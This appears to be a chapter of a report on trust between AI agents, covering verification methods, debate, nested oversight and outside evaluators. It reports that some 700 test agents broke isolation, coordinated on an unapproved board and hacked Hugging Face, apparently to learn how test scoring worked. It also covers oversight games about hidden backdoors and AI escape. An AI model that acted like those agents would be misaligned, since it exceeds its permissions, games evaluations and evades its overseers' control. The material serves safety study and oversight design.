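When D was right for three games and then wrong in two, the models that had stopped checking started again. Opus went from 1.3 checks per game to 2.5, and Sonnet from 2.2 to 2.9. These averages exclude the games in which D was wrong, so they reflect the models' memory of earlier games, not a mistake in the current one.

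Models also differed in which teammates they checked. After a single mistake by D in the first game, GPT-5.1 used 48% of its checks on D's puzzle, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet stayed at about a quarter, the share they would get by checking the four puzzles equally often. Continuing to check teammates that had never made a mistake wastes coins if only D is unreliable, but it would be the better policy if D's mistake came from a flaw that the others shared.

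Two mistakes in a row damaged trust in D more than two mistakes far apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D had failed in the first and second games, and 24% when D had failed in the first and fifth. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. An agent that just counted D's mistakes would treat the two cases about equally, or be warier in the second case because the last failure was more recent. Chen suggests that the models carry their trust forward as a short story about each teammate, and that two consecutive failures make a clearer story. This is plausible, since each agent kept a running summary between games, but the evidence is thin. Three mistakes in a row lowered Sonnet's share to 45%, which doesn't fit Chen's explanation well and may just be noise.

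GPT-5.1 finished with the most coins in every condition, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the fewest. In games with an unreliable D, 99% of the deaths among Flash's agents happened because nobody volunteered, and 1% because of a wrong password. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy. The result supports this for tasks in which delay is harmful, but the rules of the game made delay harmful. If the hospital's ordering agent waits an hour for someone to confirm a cancellation, the delay usually does very little harm, while a wrong cancellation could leave patients without an antibiotic.

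Chen ran each model only five times with a reliable D and ten times for each pattern of mistakes, and she treats the differences between models as descriptive. The puzzles use one- or two-digit numbers, and D never adapts to what the others do.

### From answers to orders

D gives answers but never orders, which is the most important limit on what it can show about obedience. A model could rightly stop checking D's arithmetic and still refuse to take instructions from it, because a good record doesn't establish what D's aims are or whether it has the authority to give instructions.

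In real teams of agents, the difference between an answer and an order isn't always clear. Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, describe a software project in which several agents discuss a design and then pass it to another agent that writes the code. An assumption in the design does little harm during the discussion, but it becomes part of an instruction once the coding agent starts building from the design. An agent that treats such material as having more authority than its source can end up doing things that no user approved.

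A researcher could measure obedience directly by keeping the wording of an order the same and changing only who seems to have sent it, such as a user, a peer, a copy of the model or an agent that claims to be a supervisor. The order would have to be one that the model could reasonably refuse. If the model obeyed the self-declared supervisor more often than an ordinary peer, the claim alone would have had an effect, even though neither sender had any authority. The claim may well have such an effect, because Chae and colleagues found that changing only the label on a piece of work changed the scores that AI judges gave it.

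### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, though CNA mentions only one.

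The agents were meant to be isolated, and none had a role that entitled it to direct the others. Under the chain of command, messages on the board should have had no more authority than a web page. OpenAI also prohibits hacking unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises it, and a message from a peer can't give that authorisation. The incident shows that many agents can take part in the same forbidden project without a legitimate instructor. The compliance tests published in March would have given little warning of this, because they didn't include agents at work.

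It's much less clear how far the agents were following each other. The board held an average of nearly 60 messages and files per agent, so they had plenty of opportunity to influence each other. But METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test's scoring worked. Agents taking the same test would probably all have had that motive before reading any messages. In that case, many of the 700 might have joined independently, just as similar models make the same mistakes in exams. The behavior of the roughly 500 agents that didn't join is equally hard to interpret, since the count doesn't distinguish agents that refused from agents that never saw the plan.

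To separate these explanations, researchers can compare agents that had read a particular message with similar agents that hadn't, at the same stage of the test. If the agents that had read it joined much more often, the message probably influenced them. Researchers would still have to check what the message said, because an agent might join after reading an order, an argument or just some useful information.

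## Checking an instruction instead of the system that gave it

An agent can sometimes act on a peer's message without judging the peer. Suppose the forecasting agent tells the hospital's ordering agent to adopt a new timetable for 40 weekly deliveries. No two lorries may use the same loading bay at once, and every refrigerated drug must arrive while the pharmacy is open. Finding such a timetable may take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the 40 entries. If the ordering agent finds no violations, the timetable meets both rules, regardless of how good the forecasting agent is at planning.

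When a result is easier to check than to produce, a judge can check it without deciding whether its producer is reliable. The lecture slides *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* argue that programs should justify their answers in a form that users can easily check. In one example, the mathematics program Mathematica 4.2 was given the contradictory conditions x = 1 and x = 2, and it wrongly reported that the smallest possible x was 2. Anyone can reject that answer by comparing it with the first condition, without knowing how the program works.

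The ordering agent can check that a timetable works by examining the timetable itself. But if the forecaster reports that no workable timetable exists, there may be no short proof for the ordering agent to check.

### Freivalds' test

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the multiplication of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n × n matrices, A and B, combines every row of A with every column of B, which takes n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. Multiplying a matrix by a vector, a single column of n numbers, takes only n².

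Suppose another system claims that the product of A and B is C. The test runs as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each of n positions to make a vector r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Separately, multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two answers differ.

A correct product always passes, but whether a wrong one passes depends on r. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the other system returns 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), step 2 gives (41, 93) and step 3 gives (41, 94), so the test catches the mistake. With r = (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43), so the test misses it. The test catches this mistake with two of the four possible vectors.

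Any wrong product passes one trial with probability at most 1/2. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d. The test rejects C unless D times r is zero in every row. In the row containing d, the result is d times one coin toss, plus a sum s that depends on the other tosses. Once those other tosses are fixed, the total is equally likely to be s or s + d, and these can't both be zero. A wrong product therefore passes 20 independent trials with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. For n = 1,000, the 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for recomputing the product.

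This guarantee is much stronger than a good record, because the probability comes from the coin tosses and holds for every pair of matrices, including ones unlike any the producer has handled before. It holds even if the producer is trying to cheat, as long as the producer can't predict the tosses. If the producer knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C. The judge should therefore choose r after receiving C, and use a proper source of random numbers, because a copy of the judge might well guess any numbers the judge made up.

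### A program that helps to check itself

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of such tests. A program checker receives a program P and one input x. It may run P on x and on any other inputs it chooses, and it must meet two conditions:

- If P is right on every input, the checker almost always accepts.
- If P's answer for x is wrong, the checker almost always rejects.

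If P is right about x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. The checker's own work must also take less time than solving the problem, so that it can't be a second program for the same task with the same mistakes. A grant abstract on Grantome presents program checking as a compromise between proving a whole program correct, which is hard, and ordinary testing, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

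The first condition allows the checker to rely on P's help. A standard example shows that this need not be circular. In it, P has to decide whether two networks, G and H, are the same, meaning that renaming the points of one can make its links match those of the other.

If P answers "same", the checker asks P further questions to work out the renaming one point at a time, then compares the links itself. If P's answer is wrong, the comparison will fail, because no renaming makes the links match.

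If P answers "different", the checker tosses a coin to pick G or H, renames its points at random and queries P on whether the result is the same as G. A correct program answers "same" when the coin picked G and "different" when it picked H. But if G and H are the same, nothing in the shuffled network shows which one the coin picked, so P can give the expected answer at most half the time. Its chance of doing so 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

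Roxanne's fuel gauge had a perfect record because her method couldn't produce any other result. Here, by contrast, if P gives a wrong answer, it must then pass a test that it can't reliably pass. A language model that rereads its own solution is closer to Roxanne's position.

For some problems, a user can even correct a program's wrong answers by running the same program on other inputs. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how around 1990. Suppose a program multiplies numbers by 7 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. It is wrong only for the input 30, which is the one the user needs. The user picks a random number r, runs the program on 30 + r and on r, and subtracts the second result from the first. Each of these inputs, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the 101 possibilities, so the chance that either result is wrong is at most about 2%. Repeating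 this with new values of r and taking the most common answer makes a mistake much less likely.

Both methods depend on a mathematical link between the answer in doubt and the answers to random questions, and nobody knows of such a link for tomorrow's antibiotic use.

### Code that arrives with a proof

Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997, makes the producer do the hard part. It lets a computer run a stranger's program safely:

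1. The owner of the receiving computer publishes a rule, such as "never write outside this block of memory".
2. The producer sends a program together with a formal proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The receiving computer works out, from the program itself, exactly what the proof has to establish.
4. A small checking program goes through the proof line by line. If every step is valid, the computer runs the program.

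If somebody tampers with the program on the way, the third step produces a different requirement. The proof then either no longer fits or still shows that the altered program is safe. The receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the program. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the producer has to find the proof and can write its code to make that possible. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise either, because the receiver checks every line of the proof instead of trusting that a proof exists.

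An instruction could come with evidence of the same kind. The forecaster could attach a proof that, after the cancellation, the recorded stock will cover the demand it forecasts for three days. The ordering agent could then be certain of the arithmetic, but it would have no more reason to trust the forecast.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Most claims about the world have no short proof. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that a judge could still assess some of these claims by listening to two AI systems argue. In their scheme, called debate, the systems defend different answers, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. Irving and colleagues hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one.

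Suppose debater A claims that the hospital used 52,000 doses of an antibiotic last year. The records contain 14,600 entries, one for each of 40 wards on each day, and the judge has time to look up only one. A has to give a total for each month. Debater B picks a month that it disputes, and A gives the daily totals for that month. B picks a day, A gives a figure for each ward, and B picks a ward. If the yearly total is false, at every level either the figures don't add up to the one above or at least one of them is false. B can keep picking false figures until only one entry is left for the judge to look up. The judge has added up at most 83 figures and doesn't need to trust either debater.

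Irving and colleagues showed that a judge capable only of quick calculations could use a debate between ideal debaters to settle questions as hard as who wins a long board game under perfect play. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

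### When neither debater can find the flaw

B won the argument about doses because it knew which figures were false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a case in which B can't find the error. A splits a question into parts and answers each one. Only one answer is wrong, but finding it would take more computing than either debater could do. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

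The paper's example, from work by Beth Barnes in 2020, is whether a number is prime. A might claim that 91 is prime because it has no divisor from 2 to 3, none from 4 to 6 and none from 7 to 9. (A number below 100 that isn't prime must have a divisor below 10.) B can show that this is false without naming a divisor. Dividing 2^(n − 1) by n leaves a remainder of 1 for any odd prime n, but the remainder is 64 when n is 91.

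With 91, B can easily find the divisor 7. If the number has 600 digits and only large divisors, no known method would let an ordinary computer find one in a reasonable time. If A divides the possibilities into 1,000 ranges and only one contains a divisor, B has a 0.1% chance of guessing which range to challenge, so it will nearly always lose even though it is right. In this case B could show the judge the remainder instead, but few disputes have such a shortcut.

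In prover-estimator debate, A, the prover, splits the question as before, but B, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is correct instead of attacking one part. A must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. B can do well without finding the flaw, because A can't find it either and so can't show which estimate is wrong. In a simplified case with q parts, if A obfuscates again in the next round, B's probability is off by at most 1/q², or 0.0001 for 100 parts.

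The paper proves that an honest debater can win without needing much more computing than its opponent, but the proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. A's argument about the 600-digit number is not stable, because the claim fails if even one range contains a divisor, though each range is 99.9% likely not to. An honest prover therefore has to find a stable argument for a true claim, and one may not exist.

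### How much debate has helped real judges

Experiments on debate need questions whose answers the researchers know and the judge doesn't. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used questions about long stories that the human debaters had read and the human judges hadn't. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

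In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models on a similar task. Weaker language models judged correctly 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help, and people 88%, compared with 60%. The debaters could support their arguments with quotations the software checked against the story. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from showing judges the relevant text, which is much easier than helping them follow reasoning beyond their ability.

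A broader study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also from 2024, supports this reading. Debate beat a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer on every type of task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had information the judge lacked. When the judge and debaters had the same information, the results were mixed. All these models are now old, and better debaters could make a judge more accurate or be better at misleading it.

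### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 mathematicians had to decide how far to believe hundreds of proofs by an AI system, some of them machine-checked. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a proof-checking program. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.

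Experts have to read the rest, and errors soon turned up. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two used its construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts related to his field and found only one with a Lean proof. In late November, Infobae reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

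The model's own confidence would be a poor substitute for this reading. Earlier in 2026, several AI systems attempted First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. They confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Another system's opinion isn't much better. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results of the October release, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". That reply is hard to interpret without knowing how often ChatGPT is right about such papers.

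A Lean proof can justify belief in a theorem even when nobody understands why it is true. One of the manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems, and it has a Lean proof. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career, could not read the paper without help from an AI system.

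Users of some results may not need the proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists a claimed method for multiplying n × n matrices in roughly n^2.25 steps. Anyone who implemented the method could check each product with Freivalds' test, which takes about n² steps per trial, without waiting for experts to approve the manuscript.

### What the machine has checked

A Lean proof supports only the statement written in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT used the correct factors in its translation and Lean accepted the result, although the original argument was wrong.

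Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which OpenAI announced in September. In one place, the written proof gives a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They say only that the Lean proof doesn't verify the written one, not that the written one is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

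This matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, as long as somebody has compared the Lean statement with the intended one. In November, five physicists accepted a later OpenAI result about Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, after checking that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

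The share of mathematics that depends on expert reading may shrink quickly. Quanta Magazine reports that in September a group of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. During another such project, the company Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. People still have to decide whether the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant.

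### What a check leaves to the judge

That decision is harder in a hospital than in mathematics, because someone has to write the rule first. Suppose the rule is that stock must always cover three days of use. An instruction to cancel a delivery could satisfy this rule only because doses that expire tomorrow count as stock. The ordering agent's check would pass, and the fault would lie with whoever forgot to exclude doses about to expire. If the forecaster also wrote the rule, the ordering agent would again be relying on the forecaster's judgement. If the ordering agent wrote it, the rule might leave out whatever that agent tends to overlook.

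Many instructions also depend on aims. The ordering agent can check the stock count and the price behind "cancel tomorrow's delivery", but it can't check how much risk of a shortage the hospital should accept to save €1,000. If the staff decide that a shortage is as bad as losing €50,000, the agent can check whether the instruction follows from that figure and the forecast.

Of the three requirements for fitness to instruct, this method removes only the need for sound judgement, and only for the claims the check covers. Freivalds' test catches a wrong matrix from a hostile producer as reliably as one from an incompetent producer, so the producer's aims don't matter for that claim either. The instructor's aims still matter for the instruction as a whole, because the instructor chooses which acceptable option to send. If 200 timetables satisfy the hospital's rules, a forecaster working for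 a rival supplier can pick the one that suits that supplier best.

A successful check doesn't give the instructor any authority either. The ordering agent can adopt a good timetable from anybody, but only if the hospital has put that agent in charge of the deliveries.

No check made beforehand can catch every harm. Switching every ward to a different antibiotic, for example, might encourage resistant bacteria that nobody notices for years. The ordering agent can reduce this risk by preferring steps the hospital can reverse. It could postpone the delivery instead of cancelling it, or try the new antibiotic on one ward first, though a short trial would probably miss resistance that takes years to spread.

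## AI systems overseeing AI systems in a chain

When nobody can check an instruction on its own, somebody has to assess the system that gave it, but that system may be too capable for people to assess directly. One proposal is for people to start by assessing a system they can still understand. If it passes, it assesses a somewhat more capable system, which assesses the next, and so on up to the system that gave the instruction. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight.

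A machine that relies on proofs can verify only weaker machines, so each machine in a chain of provers must be weaker than the one before it. Nested oversight requires weaker systems to judge stronger ones, so each judge must rely on evidence that falls short of proof.

### The argument from one step to many

The case for the chain resembles a mathematical induction:

1. People can tell whether the first system is sound, meaning that it judges well and has acceptable aims.
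2. A sound system can tell whether a slightly more capable one is sound.
3. If each judge hands over only to a system that it has found sound, every system in the chain is sound, however long the chain is.

An assessment of an AI system is only probably right, so a chain of assessments becomes less reliable as it gets longer. This wouldn't happen in a mathematical proof, where each step is certain. If each of ten steps is independently sound with probability 0.95, all ten are sound with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. For a 95% chance that all ten are sound, each step would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

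The argument also assumes that somebody notices when a step fails. Otherwise, the chain continues with an unsound judge. Suppose a separate check catches four in five failures and never raises a false alarm, and the developer redoes a step whenever the check catches a failure. The chance that all ten steps are sound then rises from 0.60 to about 0.90.

In a chain of ten AI systems, a fault in one can spread to the rest because each system judges the next. If each system independently had a 5% chance of being unsound, the last and most capable one would be unsound only 5% of the time, and the chance that all ten were sound would be 0.60. Now suppose that a sound judge picks a sound successor 95% of the time and an unsound judge never does. The chance that all ten are sound is still 0.60, but the last system is unsound 40% of the time, because any earlier fault is passed down to it. Earlier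 failures also affect more systems, so a failure at the second step makes nine of the ten unsound. The people at the bottom of the chain see ten approvals whether or not the systems are sound.

This can happen without bad intent. If the hospital's ordering agent counts doses that expire tomorrow as stock, it will not treat the same practice as a fault in its successor.

If a common flaw makes the ten systems all sound or all unsound together, the whole chain is sound with probability 0.95, compared with 0.60 if their flaws were independent. But in the other 5% of cases, no system in the chain can notice the problem, and ten approvals are no better evidence than one. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a real chain probably falls between these two cases, and multiplying ten separate test results won't give its reliability.

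### Weak teachers and strong pupils

The best-known early test of a single step is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. Nobody had a system that far outclassed its human overseers, so they let a small model stand in for the people:

1. Train a small model on a task, using correct answers.
2. Have it answer new questions, mistakes included.
3. Train a much larger model on those answers.
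4. Compare the larger model with a version of itself trained on correct answers.

They measured the result as the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

share recovered = (pupil's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, its pupil 72%, and the same pupil trained on correct answers 80%, the pupil gains 12 of a possible 20 percentage points over the teacher, a share of 60%.

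The stronger models regularly did better than the weaker models that taught them. On language tasks, GPT-4 learned from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2 and came close to the level of GPT-3.5. This required changing the training to encourage GPT-4 to stay confident in its own answers when the teacher disagreed. Results were much poorer for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the task most like judging another system.

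This is partly encouraging for a chain. A model that already knows better from its earlier training can drop some of its overseer's mistakes, so mistakes may decrease up the chain. However, the researchers needed an answer key to measure this, and the people at the bottom of a real chain wouldn't have one for the hardest questions. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models might be better at imitating their overseers' mistakes.

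A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), examines when a pupil improves on its teacher. It traces the main limits to the weak teacher and to what the training rewards. The teacher has to be accurate and well calibrated, and the pupil must not train on the teacher's answers for too long, or it will learn the mistakes too. Under certain assumptions, the pupil's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the pupil's error is at most 0.15, whereas a pupil that always agrees with its teacher gains nothing. Outside those assumptions, a disagreement may just as well be the pupil's own mistake.

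All of this concerns only whether answers are correct. A pupil could recover the whole accuracy gap and still have aims its teacher would not have noticed.

### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues tried to quantify oversight in such a chain. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or expose an opponent, and measured how well each model played each role. They took each model's general ability from its score on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two answers. The scores work like chess ratings, and a model rated 400 points below another should win about one vote in 11 against it.

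The table shows their estimates for an overseer that starts 400 points below the final system it must oversee, assuming the chain has the best number of steps.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
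| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In the other three games, the chain usually fails at this gap. Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

To calculate these rates, Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins one step with probability

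p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins every step, so its probability of success is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of winning each step. Adding steps makes the gap in ability at each one smaller but gives the overseers more contests to win. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the overseer or the system it oversees has the advantage when the two are equally able. In the invented example below, the total gap is 800 points, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role.

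| Steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

A chain therefore helps when the task favours the overseer. When it doesn't, intermediate judges only add places to fail, and a single step is best. Engels and colleagues prove a version of this and find it in their games. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, where overseers gained more from general ability than opponents did, the best number of steps grew with the gap in ability. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more, and two steps were best only over a middle range of gaps. More capable models produced working backdoors more often in that game, but they were no better at hiding them.

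Most developers would also have to repeat the process with every new generation of models. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the cumulative risk, assuming that a single failure is permanent. If each chain has a 5% chance of failing, a company that runs one a year has an even chance of a failure within about 13.5 years, and a company that runs one a month has an even chance within about 13.5 months.

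I would not read much into the exact percentages. The researchers assigned the opponents their role, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The experiments tested only single steps, and the multiplication treats those steps as independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink. The condition for adding steps at all is probably the more durable result, since a developer can measure whether a given kind of assessment favours the overseer.

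### A compiler that corrupts its successors

In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a corrupted early step can survive later inspection. His lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* is about compilers, the programs that translate source code, which people can read, into machine code, which computers run. A compiler is itself a program, and developers normally use the old version to compile the new one. Compilers therefore form a chain, each one producing the next. Thompson's attack works like this:

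1. Alter the compiler so that, when it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
2. Alter it again so that, when it compiles a compiler, it adds both alterations.
3. Compile this version once, install it, and put the original source code back.

From then on, the source code of both programs is clean. But compiling the clean compiler source with the installed compiler produces another corrupted compiler, and reading the source will never show why.

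In 2005 David Wheeler published a test for this attack, which uses a second compiler that other people built independently:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's clean source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the final result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

The program from the first step differs from the suspect compiler because two compilers translate the same source differently, but it should do what the source describes. When it compiles that source in the second step, it should therefore produce exactly what an unaltered version of the suspect compiler would produce. If the output matches the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, unless the second compiler contains the same hidden alteration. The test needs a compiler that produces the same output every time, and it can't show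 that the source code is harmless.

This method is useful because the second compiler can be slow and produce clumsy machine code, as long as it translates this one program correctly and does not share the flaw. Similarly, a mediocre AI assessor from an unrelated line may expose a fault in an AI judge that a highly capable relative of the judge would miss. Thompson's warning also applies to AI judges. A judge whose verdicts train its successor can pass on an undocumented fault, which people who read only the written rules for the models will not find.

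The bit-by-bit comparison does not carry over, because a trained model has no source code in Wheeler's sense. A company's written rules describe how the model should behave, but they don't determine its internal numbers. Two training runs on the same material can give different numbers, and two sound judges will sometimes disagree, so a difference doesn't prove that either judge is faulty. Agreement doesn't prove that both are sound, and truly independent judges are harder to find than independent compilers. Thompson's alteration also copied itself exactly, whereas a fault in a judge may weaken or grow as it passes through training.

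A developer could have two separately built AI judges assess the same successor, then have people examine the cases where the judges disagree. This would catch faults that only one judge has, but not faults that both share.

Pranav V and colleagues apply Thompson's point to teams of coding agents. They propose that each agent pass on a record with its work, stating what it checked and what it could not. In their example, an agent hands over a design with a note that it hasn't checked the version of one component. The proposal is untested. It would help when an honest agent has left a gap, but a corrupted agent could falsify the record, since each agent writes its own.

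### Who makes the final check

Nobody runs a ten-step chain today, but companies already use models to assess other models. In each case, it's worth asking where the final judgement comes from.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings, so the figure is a Claude model's estimate of how much Claude did. If the model overrated Claude's share equally throughout, the 26% is too high but the rise is still informative. If a newer model rated the later months, or if Claude had become better at describing its own contribution, part of the rise could come from changes in the ratings rather than in the work. People could check this by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

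Anthropic also has automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that work on making models behave as intended. In August 2026 it tested them on ten target failures. Naming the failures beforehand is better than asking the agents whether their research is good, because it gives people something definite to check. But the test covers only faults already recognised, and its value depends heavily on who decides whether the agents succeeded. If another Claude model decides, the final judgement still comes from an AI system in the chain.

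People outside the chain made the final check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that working code is poor evidence of sound research. A judge that looked mainly at whether the experiments ran might have passed both. The researchers could tell working code from sound research because they had already studied the questions. That kind of check takes a lot of work and isn't available for a question nobody has studied.

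The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows that people can be nominally in charge of the final check yet do less of it themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI. To read all of the agents' 70,000 messages and files in that time, each researcher would have had to read nearly 4,000 a day. They instead handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they reported had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

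The researchers were right to disclose this, and I doubt they had a better option, but it means that AI agents did part of their investigation of AI agents.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The main response so far has been to bring in more people. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators would support the assumption that somebody notices failures in the chain, but only if they reached their conclusions without depending on the models or the company.

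The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, tries to define this independence. It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on what they find. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

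Anthropic's first evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic pays for the work, although Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

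The main dispute soon became what evaluators could publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. This is a real difficulty because the details that make a model valuable may also show whether it is dangerous.

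Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire followed on 16 November. The table compares three of the arrangements. The terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Details of Apollo's publication rights come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

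| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but not to customer data or model architecture | Limited to agreed questions | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | Nothing learned from talks with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

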